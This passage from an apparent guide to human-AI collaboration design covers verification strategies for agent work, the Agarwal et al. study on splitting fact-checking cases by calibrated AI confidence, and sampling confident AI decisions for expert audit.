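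| Easy to verify | Let the agent finish, then test the result automatically | Test the result automatically before it takes effect |
| Hard to verify | Keep earlier versions and review a sample of the work | Involve an expert early and require approval before the final step |

A task is easy to verify only if the test covers what the user cares about, and the accuracy scores of the circular models didn't cover that.

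### Choosing a design from measured responses

Designers can also measure how people respond to an AI and divide the work accordingly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for fact-checking, where people or an AI judged whether statements were true. The method requires the AI's confidence to be well calibrated, so that statements it rates 90% likely to be true are true 90% of the time.

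The designer measures how often people are right when shown each level of AI confidence. Suppose people are right 85% of the time when the AI is 95% confident. The AI should decide those cases alone, because people sometimes override it when they shouldn't. If the AI is 60% confident and people are right 70% of the time, people should decide. The designer doesn't need to know why people respond as they do, as long as their accuracy at a given confidence level doesn't depend on how the rest of the system works.

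Agarwal and colleagues used these measurements to predict how well five designs would work, then tested them in a second experiment. All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its estimate. People did about as well without the estimate, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases. When people had to decide every case, though, seeing the AI's estimate helped, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact figure.

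The participants gave the AI's predictions roughly the right weight, but they used the AI too little because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In the earlier study, radiologists gave the AI's predictions far too little weight. A design that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, so designers need to measure again for each new group or task.

The method is harder to apply to agents, whose work is rarely a yes-or-no decision. It also requires known right answers, and few are available when errors are hidden. Designers could get some by having experts check a random sample of results, or by planting errors.

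Letting an AI handle every case it is confident about also means nobody sees its confident errors. If it decides 10,000 cases with 99% confidence, about 100 will be wrong even if its confidence is well calibrated. If it becomes overconfident after an update, there will be more errors, and its confidence scores won't reveal the increase. To detect this, designers would have to keep sending some confident cases to experts. By the 3/n rule, if experts review 300 of these cases chosen at random and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, provided they would have caught any error.
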